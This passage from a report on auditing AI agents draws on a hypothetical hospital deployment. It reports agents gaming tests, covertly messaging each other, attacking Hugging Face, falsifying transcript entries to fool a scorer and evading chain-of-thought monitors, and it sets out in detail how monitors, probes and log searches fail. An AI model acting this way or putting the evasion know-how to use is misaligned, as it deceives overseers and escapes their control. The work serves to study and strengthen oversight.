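Training also reduced how often the model followed the operator's instruction when a user's conflicted with it, from 72% to 61%. A hospital group that relies on written limits wouldn't want that. It can avoid the problem by leaving the working agent unchanged and training a separate copy that only answers questions about the agent's transcripts. When Li and colleagues tested this, the copy was slightly worse than the model trained directly at detecting hidden objectives and considerably worse at revealing their details, and it no longer withstood the cover stories. It still did much better than the untrained model. However, the copy only reads the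 transcript, so it can't supply anything the transcript lacks.

### Reading the chain of thought

An auditor can read what the agent wrote while it was working instead of asking it afterwards. OpenAI was able to report that both of its agents had considered whether to keep the monitoring, presumably because it had their written reasoning or the messages they exchanged. Without that text, the first incident might have looked like a misunderstanding of the rule about messages.

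Agents can be very frank in their reasoning in ordinary conditions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined coding tasks in which a test contradicted the specification, so an agent could cheat by satisfying the test. In 454 of 467 cheating episodes (97%), two judges agreed that the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning. In 161, the agent described its own approach as a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 163 it wondered whether somebody checking the work would catch it. Some models admitted far more to the user afterwards than others, so the reasoning was often a better source than the report.

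If every model's reasoning revealed its actions that reliably, finding no sign of an act there would be strong evidence of innocence. Suppose 97% of guilty agents reveal the act in their reasoning, and 1% of innocent agents appear to reveal one. Finding nothing would then lower a 10% probability of guilt to about 0.3%. If only half of the guilty agents revealed the act, finding nothing would lower that probability only to about 5%.

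Recent evidence suggests that models' chains of thought are becoming less revealing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the chain of thought.

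OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. It has found no evidence that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is encouraging, but if the monitor that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, part of the drop could be because Astra reveals less in its reasoning.

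An agent's remarks about being tested may also understate its awareness of tests. According to Transformer, a publication that covers AI, Astra mentioned evaluations much more often than its predecessor even though it writes down less of its reasoning overall, so its real awareness could be higher still. Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

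The chain of thought may also be better for predicting an unauthorised action than for predicting a lie about it. Fayyazi and colleagues had a language model read the agents' history and reasoning. Just before an action, the model distinguished unauthorised actions from others with an AUROC of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Just before the final report, it predicted false reports with an AUROC of 0.66. Agents apparently wrote out plans for the action more often than plans for the false report.

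As evidence, the chain of thought is therefore similar to the agent's answers. A written plan to conceal something is strong evidence of concealment, but auditors still need to check it against the agent's actions, because models also consider plans that they then drop. Reasoning with no such plan is only weak evidence that the agent concealed nothing, and how weak depends on the model. AI reviewers also face the risk that the text they are reading will mislead them.

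### Reading the model's internal activity

While a model processes text, it calculates long lists of numbers, its *activations*, from which it produces the next token. The agent doesn't write these as it would a report, so they could reveal something it leaves out. Researchers collect activations from runs whose outcome they know and train a simple program, a *probe*, to recognise the pattern that accompanies a given outcome.

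Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, trained a probe to detect false reports of completed work. They gave tasks to three fairly small open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Some tasks were impossible as set, for example because a file wouldn't open or a download wasn't available. A run counted as faithful if the agent reported the problem, and as unfaithful if it guessed the content or used another source without disclosing it and then claimed success. Of 3,210 runs, 940 were unfaithful.

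The probe combines activations from three parts of a run: the first step, when the model has just received the task; the last two or three steps before the report, with more weight on the later ones; and the moment just before the model writes the report. It then calculates

risk = σ(w · z + b)

where z is the combined list of numbers, w and b are values learned from the labelled runs, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1.

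On tasks it wasn't trained on, the probe reached an F1 of 0.79 to 0.80 and an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. The best language-model judges that read transcripts reached an F1 of 0.70 to 0.77 and an AUROC of at most 0.84. However, the judges were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, both old models by October 2026. A current judge could narrow or close the gap, since FaithDetector, the claim checker that uses GPT-6 Astra, did better than these judges, though on different data.

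It is also unclear exactly what the probe detects. Every unfaithful run came from an impossible task, while many faithful runs came from tasks that worked normally, so part of the probe's score could come from detecting that a task had failed rather than whether the agent would be honest about it. An auditor would want to see its score on failed tasks alone. The probe was also less accurate on types of prompt that were missing from its training data. For one model, F1 fell to 0.70 on the prompt asking for honesty when the researchers left that prompt out of training.

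Xu and colleagues also used the probe while agents were running. If the risk score exceeded 0.5, the system told the agent to review its evidence and correct its work or its report. With a prompt that pressed the agent not to give up, this reduced unfaithful reports from 81% to 20% for one model and from 58% to 18% for another. An auditor who later runs the same probe on those reports should expect low scores, because the system has already made the agent revise the reports that scored high. Low scores would then be weaker evidence of honesty than if the probe had not been used during the run.

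Fayyazi and colleagues' comparison was more demanding because their text monitors included a classifier trained on everything the agent had read and written. Each row gives the AUROC just before the agent acted or reported.

| What the monitor predicts | Activations | Trained text classifier | Language model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unauthorised action | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
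| A false report, all prompts | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| A false report, agent told to keep permissions out of its reasoning | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

Activations clearly beat the language model only in the last row, where the agents were told to hide part of their reasoning. Even there, the lead over the text classifier was small enough to be due to chance. The main advantage of activations was that checking an action with them took a tiny fraction of the computing power that the language model needed.

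In tests for unauthorised actions, the probe flagged 84% to 98% of violations and 7% to 14% of permitted actions, depending on the model. At rates of about 90% and 10%, a flag would raise the hospital group's suspicion from 10% to 50%, and no flag would lower it to about 1%. So a flag is much weaker evidence of a violation than an admission, but the absence of a flag is stronger evidence of innocence than the agent's denial.

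This assumes that the agent knows it is breaking a rule. Fayyazi and colleagues say their probe detects the model's belief that an action is unauthorised. When attackers inserted instructions that appeared to come from the user, the agents took them as genuine, and the probe didn't react until the researchers retrained it on examples of such attacks. A monitoring agent that wrongly believes it may open patient records could escape detection in the same way. The researchers also didn't test agents trained to hide their intentions from the probe, and they cite other work in which models evaded such monitors.

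### What the operator can use without controlling the model

The hospital group rents its model from a vendor, which limits its choice of methods.

| Method | What the group needs | Available without control of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the agent | The agent with its original context | Yes |
| Training a model to admit things | Permission to train a copy | Only if the vendor offers it |
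| Reading the chain of thought | The full written reasoning | Only if the vendor releases it |
| Reading activations | The model's parameters, or the vendor's help | No |

Questioning works best soon after the run, before the harness has summarised or deleted the context. In a new session without the transcript, the agent can only guess what it did that night. The group should save the context as it was at the end of the run and question a copy, with all tools switched off, so that the questions can't affect the working agent.

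The wording may matter too. Li and colleagues learned the most from their trained model when they asked a multiple-choice question before open ones. When they opened with "What is your secret objective?", the model more often denied having one or refused to answer. Questions about whether it had done anything harmful worked worst, perhaps because models avoid calling themselves harmful. The group would do better to ask "Which files did you open between 03:00 and 03:30?" than "Did you do anything wrong?"

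The group can train a separate copy if the vendor lets customers fine-tune its models, which is how Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1. It can't access activations unless it switches to an open-weight model. It wouldn't have to save them during the run, because an auditor can recalculate them by feeding the stored text through the same model, as long as the record contains exactly what the model read and wrote.

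If the group has only transcripts, it could train a text classifier like the one in the last table, which predicted false reports better than activations did under most conditions. Training it would take a few hundred labelled reports, and some of those could come from claims the auditor has already checked against the gateway's log.

The group can also change the agent's instructions. In tests by Xu and colleagues, replacing the instruction not to give up with a request to report failures and limitations reduced unfaithful reports from 81% to 33% for one model and from 58% to 38% for another. But such prompts can backfire. When Fayyazi and colleagues tried a prompt designed to prevent false claims of success, gpt-oss asserted that it had complied with the rules 42% of the time, up from 16%. The group should therefore test any new wording on questions it already knows the answers to.

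## Reading more logs than people can read

Somebody has to read the record to check the agent's answers and reports. At two minutes per entry, reading all 12,000 of the agent's checks would take the hospital group 400 hours a month, more than two full-time jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the general problem that agents produce actions and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them.

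A program can answer some questions without anyone reading the logs, such as which services the agent checked each day or whether two logs match. Deciding whether the agent overlooked a notice on a page takes judgement. For that, the group can read a random sample, search for suspicious entries, have an AI model read everything, or combine these methods.

### What a clean sample of 300 means

Suppose auditors pick 300 of the 12,000 entries at random and find no violation. If a share p of all entries are violations, the chance of a clean sample is about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

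(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

The group can therefore be 95% confident that violations make up less than about 1% of entries, but there could still be almost 120 violations.

The calculation assumes that the auditors recognise every violation they read. If they catch only 70%, the bound rises to 1% / 0.7 ≈ 1.4%, or about 170 violations.

For serious violations, even a very low rate is too high. Suppose the agent opened patient records in 5 of the 12,000 entries. Each of the five has a 2.5% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

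1 − (1 − 300/12,000)⁵ ≈ 12%

If auditors catch 70% of the violations they read, their chance of noticing one is only about 8%. The table shows how quickly sampling becomes less effective as violations become rarer.

| Violations among 12,000 entries | Chance that 300 random entries include one | Entries needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 95% | 295 |
| 60 | 78% | 585 |
| 12 | 26% | 2,650 |
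| 5 | 12% | 5,410 |
| 1 | 2.5% | 11,400 |

Sampling works well for common problems. If the agent misjudged the page in 30 of the 300 entries, the group can estimate that it does so in 10% of all checks, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 14%. A random sample can also reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, but not services that the agent never checked.

The estimate also fails if the agent can tell in advance which actions will be audited. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) simulated an agent that knew which fifth of its tasks would be audited and misbehaved only in the others. It attempted a violation in 79.2% of tasks, but the audit estimated 0%. In a test with a real model, GPT-4.1-mini followed a planted instruction to skip the violation whenever it saw an audit notice. It didn't exploit subtler clues, such as the small delays that an audit causes. The hospital group can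 avoid the problem by drawing its sample after the month ends, when the agent can no longer change what it did.

### Searching the whole record

A program can search every log entry, but only for specified signs. To find requests that opened patient records, it could search all 12,000 requests for the address of the patient database. Unlike a sample of 300, this search would find all five violations if each request used that address. It would miss a patient's file quoted in an error log.

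The wording of a search matters more when the search is for behaviour. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which agents had done unexpectedly badly. Some agents had refused to carry out key steps, so the researchers searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because the models refused in many different ways. An AI reviewer, a language model that reads transcripts and flags problems, can recognise a refusal that contains none of those words.

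The researchers used Inspect Scout, an open-source library for transcript analysis. An auditor can use it to build a database of transcripts, browse and search them, and run *scanners* on all of them. A scanner is either a simple program, such as a keyword search, or a language model prompted with a question about each transcript.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports using Docent, another tool of this kind, to examine a test in which agents act as airline customer service staff. Two language models read the agents' logs alongside the instructions and the official answers, and judged whether the grading was right. After checking the results by hand, the researchers concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Removing those tasks raised the agents' average score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

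Both tools were used here to check tests of AI models, and some habits from that work don't suit an audit. In their example, Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs before analysis. A hospital group that did the same would throw out the transcript of the subagent that stopped after 14 of its 50 services. Other advice from Dubois and colleagues does suit an audit. They suggest deliberately reading runs that hit errors or limits, and successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. They also suggest reading about five turns on either side of a suspicious moment, which often helps more than reading the whole transcript.

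### How much AI reviewers catch

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested an AI reviewer on recorded runs of agents doing office work. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged each action in light of the agent's earlier actions. It flagged a run if it called one action malicious or three suspicious. Of the 149 test runs, 81 were unsafe. The reviewer caught 81.5% of those and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs.

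The researchers also tried a version in which simple rules selected which actions the model read. It used 69% fewer tokens, caught 72.8% of the unsafe runs and raised half as many false alarms.

Suppose these rates held for single entries in the hospital group's log, with five violations among the 12,000. The last row assumes that staff have time to read only 300 of the flagged entries and pick them at random.

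| | AI reads every action | Rules select what the AI reads |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| False alarms | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Entries flagged | 1,419 | 711 |
| Violations flagged, on average | 4.1 of 5 | 3.6 of 5 |
| Violations that staff find | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Staff find more violations with the version that flags fewer of them, because they waste less time on false alarms. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model of a regulator. When people have little time to review what the AI flags, its false-alarm rate matters as much as how much it detects. Either version would still do much better than a random sample of 300, which would contain 0.125 of the five violations on average.

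The hospital group shouldn't expect exactly these rates. Routine status pages would probably cause fewer false alarms than office work. But a reviewer would probably also catch fewer violations in an unfiltered log. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs on which an automatic check and another language model agreed, which removed many borderline cases, and they left out runs in which the agent attempted something unsafe but didn't complete it.

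The vendor's safety filters sometimes blocked the reviewer's requests, mostly when the transcript was malicious. The researchers counted each blocked request as an alarm. If the hospital group treated blocked requests as missing data, it could miss some of the worst entries.

### The transcripts that Anthropic's search missed

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic looked for similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

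Anthropic was right to search, because random sampling would almost certainly have missed all six runs. A sample of 300 runs had only about a 1.3% chance of including any of them, and a 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000.

But there was a fourth incident. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on an AI agent for the search, and that the agent had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. One recorded a break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, though the July post had dated the earliest incidents to April.

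Nobody had given the reviewer the transcript, so a better reviewer would not have prevented this error. A statement such as "We reviewed 141,006 runs" doesn't show how many runs were left out. To find the missing runs, the auditor lists every run before the review, using a source that the search doesn't control, such as the harness's run numbers or the vendor's bills. Afterwards, the auditor compares this list with the transcripts that the reviewer opened.

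An AI reviewer can also misread a log. Anthropic later tested one of its AI monitors on the most serious of the incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The agent had written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and flagged only about 1% of its actions. When the monitor saw the same actions without the agent's reasoning, it flagged about 50%. An operator can therefore run a reviewer twice, with and without the agent's reasoning, and have a person check the entries where the verdicts differ.

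Both errors also occurred in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The AI reviewer caught ten unsafe runs when it read every action but missed them when rules selected what it read. In five of these runs, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of the skipped actions were browser clicks that the log identified only by a number, so the rules couldn't detect which button the agent had pressed. In the other five runs, the reviewer read the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

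Filters need particular care with a monitoring agent. Zhang and colleagues started with a rule that selected any action that could change something or send information out. A hospital agent that opens a patient record does neither, so a filter like this would skip that action even though the group has forbidden it.

In Anthropic's second, much wider search, a scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of how many the search misses. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and more often if the incidents resemble each other.

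### Measuring a reviewer before relying on it

The most direct way to test a reviewer is to give it cases that people have already labelled. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends starting with a general question, reading some transcripts, and turning the question into precise conditions for a violation. The auditor then compares the reviewer's labels with human ones on transcripts that nobody used to write those conditions.

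Results on familiar transcripts can be far too good. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to improve their rules and the reviewer's instructions over five rounds:

| Runs | Unsafe runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 80 used for the improvements | 95.0% | 7.5% |
| 74 held back for a first check | 78.0% | 24.2% |
| 149 in the final test | 72.8% | 5.9% |

The false-alarm rate differed fourfold between the two sets of unfamiliar runs. The sets contained only 33 and 68 safe runs, so part of the difference may be chance. A hospital group that measured its reviewer's false-alarm rate once, on a few dozen cases, could be just as far off.

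Percent agreement with people is misleading when violations are rare. With 5 violations among 12,000 entries, a reviewer that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human auditor 99.96% of the time. The group should separately report the share of violations the reviewer catches and the share of clean entries it flags. It should also have two people label some of the same entries, because if they often disagree, the rule is too vague.

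If violations are rare, the group won't have enough of them to measure how many the reviewer catches. It can make more by planting violations in copies of real transcripts, which tests the reviewer, whereas planting faults in the environment tests the agent. For example, an auditor could insert a request for a patient's file into 50 copies. If the reviewer finds 35, it catches an estimated 70%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 81%. The 1.4% bound from the sample of 300 could then be as high as 1.8% if the same reviewer read that sample.

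To test for both kinds of error, the auditor should add the altered copies to a duplicate of the full log store and run the whole search on it. Giving them directly to the reviewer would test only whether it misreads them. Anthropic would have discovered the gap in its search if it had planted a test case among the transcripts that the search missed.

Double review can estimate a reviewer's catch rate without planted cases. Suppose two reviewers read the same entries, and people confirm 40 violations from the first reviewer's flags and 30 from the second's, with 24 flagged by both. The first reviewer found 24 of the second's 30, so it probably catches about 80% of violations. This estimate is too high if both reviewers tend to miss the same things.

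For that reason, a second copy of the same model adds little. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grades for how independent an audit is. If a company's audit team checks an agent with another agent that comes from the same model family and uses the same data connections, the audit gets a grade of 0, which is no better than letting the agent audit itself. In the paper's more independent example, an outside firm uses a different vendor's model and fixed rules. The grades are based on reasoning, and nobody has measured how many more violations the more independent audit would catch.

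Once the group has both error rates, it can correct a count of flags:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of violations caught − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the reviewer flags 12.5% of entries. If it catches 81.5% of violations and wrongly flags 11.8% of other entries, as Zhang and colleagues measured when it read every action, the true violation rate is (12.5 − 11.8) / (81.5 − 11.8), or about 1%. But if its false-alarm rate on this log were 10%, the true violation rate would be 3.5%. So when violations are rare, the flags are useful for finding them but unreliable for estimating how many there are.

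Two objections to AI review are that checking reviewers with more reviewers never ends, and that reading long transcripts with the best models is expensive. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* replies that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting over thousands of steps, so a model can be a good reviewer even if it is an unreliable agent. This is convincing for ordinary mistakes, but less so when the agent argues in its own text that it did nothing wrong, as the Mythos 5 case shows.

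### When to sample and when to search

Whether to sample the logs or search every entry depends on how many violations the group can tolerate. A random sample is enough to estimate how often the agent misjudges a page, with a known margin of error. If even one violation would be serious, as with patient records, the group has to search every entry, because a sample will probably miss a single violation.

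The best plan is usually to search first and then sample the entries the search did not flag. With the second version of the AI reviewer, staff would read the 711 flagged entries and a random 300 of the other 11,289. At two minutes each, this would take about 34 hours, compared with 400 for reading every entry. The flagged entries would contain three or four of the five violations on average. The sample would show whether the reviewer had missed a common kind of problem.

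Even if a sample of the unflagged entries contained no violations, there could still be up to about 110 among all the unflagged entries. For the patient-records rule, the group would do better to spend those ten hours on a second search using different signs, such as the format of patient numbers in the returned pages.

### When more auditing leads to better hiding

Auditing could also change what agents do, whereas so far we have assumed a fixed number of violations for the auditor to find. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden analyse this in a 2026 working paper, *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* In their model, according to Market Business News, a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent either stays within its authority or breaks the rules, and if it breaks them, it can put effort into hiding what it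 did.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, one agent gains 10 points from a violation and another gains 50. An agent that is caught loses 1,000 points. An agent can give up 12 points to hide its traces so that an audit finds evidence only one time in ten.

If the provider audits 0.5% of actions, an agent loses 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 points on average for an open violation, and both agents break the rules openly. If the provider audits 2%, an agent loses 20 points on average for an open violation and 12 + 2 = 14 for a hidden one. Losing 14 points is still too much for the first agent, so it now obeys. The second agent gains 50 points from a violation, so it keeps breaking the rules but hides its traces.

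| Actions audited | Agent that gains 10 | Agent that gains 50 | Chance of catching each violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 0.5% |
| 2% | Obeys | Violates and hides it | 0.2% |

Four times as much auditing has halved the violations, but the provider is now less likely to catch each remaining one. If both agents act equally often, the provider catches only a fifth as many violations as before and could easily conclude that the problem has almost disappeared.

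Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model if evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn before it acts which actions will be audited, and the provider can make the penalty large enough. In the example, if hiding never worked and the penalty were 10,000 points, auditing just over 0.5% of actions would deter both agents.

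The first condition matters most, because no penalty can make up for failing to meet it. If the second agent could spend 12 points on complete erasure, it would end up 38 points ahead regardless of the penalty or the number of audits. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), another theoretical model, adds that agents have a strong incentive to attack an audit that they believe in and can reach. Both arguments support keeping the log where the agent can't change it.

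Gans and Holden's model has a remedy besides deterrence for tasks that can't be solved. An agent that gets credit only for finishing loses nothing by trying something unauthorised, since it would get no credit for stopping either. Rewarding it for reporting that the task is impossible removes the incentive to try.

All of this is theory and may not describe real agents. It assumes that an agent weighs gains against penalties, but a language model has a penalty to weigh only if training has given it one. The hospital group rents its model and can't train it, so its audits may not deter any violations, though they would still reveal them.

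*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* reports an experiment in which a stated threat of review deterred only one of the models tested from cheating, while stating the rule explicitly deterred all of them. This suggests that clear instructions may do more to prevent cheating than the prospect of an audit. But the agents couldn't tamper with their logs, so the experiment didn't test whether auditing leads agents to hide cheating better.

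A fuller test would give agents the same tempting tasks at several audit rates, tell them the rate, and let some of them edit a log that they believe is the only one. A second log outside their reach would record what they did. The model predicts that as the rate rises, fewer agents will break the rules, and those that do will edit the log more often. If agents behaved the same at 1% and at 50%, we would have little reason to count on audits as a deterrent.

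## A full investigation and the access it needed

Over six days in July and August 2026, three outside researchers worked at OpenAI's offices to find out what its agents had done when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing these agents on hacking tasks. The case is relevant here because the records were incomplete, partly falsified and far too long for anyone to read. It provides little evidence of how well an agent monitors, since these weren't monitoring agents.

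*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) devotes much of its 91 pages to how the researchers got their evidence and what could be wrong with it. Two of the three came from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 used an internal store of software packages to leave each other messages. Many had impossible tasks, and they worked together to look for a way to cheat the program that scored them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without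 knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

### The messages and the transcripts

The first main source was the agents' message board. On 20 July, OpenAI copied the part of the package store that held it, which contained about 20 million files and directories. Of these, 1.2 million began with "zz", the letters the agents used to start their messages. Most were fragments of files that the agents had split up to send. Once reassembled, the messages came to just over 70,000 items, made up of about 6,000 files, 63,000 other messages and a few thousand items that Wijk and colleagues couldn't classify.

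The second source was the agents' transcripts. During the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, OpenAI provided about 80 and then about 200 more. It had found them by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web addresses or the vulnerabilities the agents had used. This search could easily have missed an agent that helped with the attack in a way OpenAI hadn't noticed.

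On 3 August, the researchers proposed a broader set of data. They offered to continue without it as long as their report could state the limitation, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting the data would take much longer. During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, they found evidence that the roughly 285 transcripts they had by then covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI repeated their analysis on a larger sample, estimated the share at about 30%, and invited them back.

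For the last visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a much simpler rule. The rule included every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July, by either of the two models involved, whose transcript contained the message board's address. With the earlier batches, this brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts after removing duplicates, all of which included the agent's raw chain of thought. An outsider can understand a rule like this and work out what it would miss, such as an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

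The additional transcripts changed the findings. Until the last visit, the researchers did not know that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, and they could not follow the agents' larger projects from beginning to end. If they had published after the second visit, they would have acknowledged that data was missing without knowing that the data they had included false entries.

### Tracing messages back to their authors

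To measure how complete the transcripts were, the researchers drew random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the moment when an agent wrote each one. If they could find 90 out of 100, the transcripts contained roughly 90% of the activity on the board. This is reconciliation on a sample, done only from the board to the transcripts. The two records shared no identifier, so an AI agent had to search at length for each match.

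In the first attempt, 15 of 100 random messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers identified who wrote three of them. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and identified six. If a message has no known author, its transcript may be missing or the search may not have been thorough enough. OpenAI then drew 2,000 messages and narrowed them down to about 300 that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of those, then adjusted for missed matches to reach its figure of about 30%.

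On the last visit, with about 1,300 transcripts, the results for another 100 messages were very different:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that part of its run | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action | 1 |
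| Found an agent whose script probably sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

These add up to 101. In the report's text, there are six messages between the 93 and the one without an author, so one message probably appears twice.

In the two reset cases, the system had returned the agent's machine and memory to an earlier state. Both messages came from the same agent, which later saw them on the board and wrote in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them.

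Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of what happened on the board. The difference is activity by known agents that is missing from their transcripts. With a sample of 100, the 95% interval is about 86% to 97% for the share of activity captured and about 95% to almost 100% for the share of messages written by known agents, so "well over 95%" is a slightly stronger claim than the sample alone supports. A separate estimate, based on when resets happened and how long they lasted, suggests that resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the amount missing from the transcripts.

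Like any reconciliation, this can't find what is missing from both records. Unlike capture-recapture, it doesn't try to estimate how much that is. Some agents exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within the package store, a figure the researchers found plausible but didn't check carefully.

Messages could also have disappeared from the board before anyone copied it. The researchers saw agents try to delete messages and fail. But by 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that ran the store, and OpenAI copied the board a day later. The researchers had no transcripts from those last days. They think deletions are unlikely to have affected their data much, partly because the agents had little reason to delete anything.

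OpenAI itself erased an earlier board by accident. Agents had been leaving messages in the package store since May, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. The security team rebuilt the store, which also erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the people leading the response didn't know the board existed. Other records survived, since OpenAI can still quote an agent's reasoning about its first note on 12 May. But an operator should still copy a system before repairing it after an incident, even if the problem looks like an ordinary crash.

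### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave only an approximate start and end time for each run, with no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those timestamps with the time and computing power available. The researchers could therefore tell what each agent had done and in what order, but not which of two agents had acted first.

They solved this by looking for moments when an agent saw the time, for example when it asked its computer for the date or when a web server's response included it. (Often the agent saw the time only because it had internet access that it wasn't supposed to have.) They then spaced the steps between those moments evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 and then, 20 steps later, 14:10, the fifth step after 14:00 would be dated 14:02:30.

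The researchers checked the method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. These results overstate the method's accuracy because the tests only cover places with other known times nearby, so the researchers also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The ten times that agents had seen were correct to within seconds, and the ten estimates in between were correct to within a few minutes.

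Errors of minutes matter for questions about who did something first, though not for an event that unfolded over days. One agent appeared to have falsified an entry before the message board existed. The researchers think either the date is wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the entry wasn't false after all. An operator can avoid this work by having the harness write the time next to every entry.

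### Falsified entries

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, the agents had falsified entries, so the recorded command or result differed from what had happened.

The agents did this to deceive the scorer. They believed it would read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended vulnerability, although OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this. At least a fifth of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier estimates with looser criteria came to about half. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents' reasoning about tampering was always about the automatic scorer and never about human readers.

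Wijk and colleagues report that the falsified entries they found were all small tests and easy to recognise. In one, a test word appeared where the command's output should have been. They looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but they couldn't rule it out, because a good forgery looks like an ordinary entry. The AI reviewers that searched for false entries also missed some known ones, including those of the agent that had founded the message board. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the run, which could have contained the evidence.

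They argue against a large undetected forgery by pointing to the big gap between these simple tests and tampering that removes all evidence of itself. If any agent had got that far, they would expect to find cases in between. This is fairly convincing for methods the agents developed together, because the agents shared their progress on the board. It's less convincing for a single agent that changed one important entry and told nobody.

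The agents also tried to change what their transcripts already contained. They edited log files they could reach, but this didn't affect OpenAI's transcripts, which came from a different logging system. Keeping the transcripts out of reach didn't prevent the falsified entries, however, because some agents had learned to influence what that system received and recorded. A second record, such as the logs of the server where the command was supposed to run, could expose this.

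The chain of thought also helped, because agents sometimes wrote there openly that a falsification had worked. A search found no evidence that agents manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer. The reasoning contradicted the false entries, unlike in the Mythos 5 case at Anthropic, where the agent's reasoning had misled the monitor. So an auditor should keep records of both the reasoning and the actions and look for places where they disagree.

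### Leaving the reading to AI agents

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person would need about 50 hours to read even one million tokens, which is very roughly 750,000 words, and more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 worth of computing. These agents went through the whole set twelve times, each time looking for one kind of behaviour, such as attacks on Hugging Face or attempts to deceive people. They listed the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. The researchers then read selected passages.

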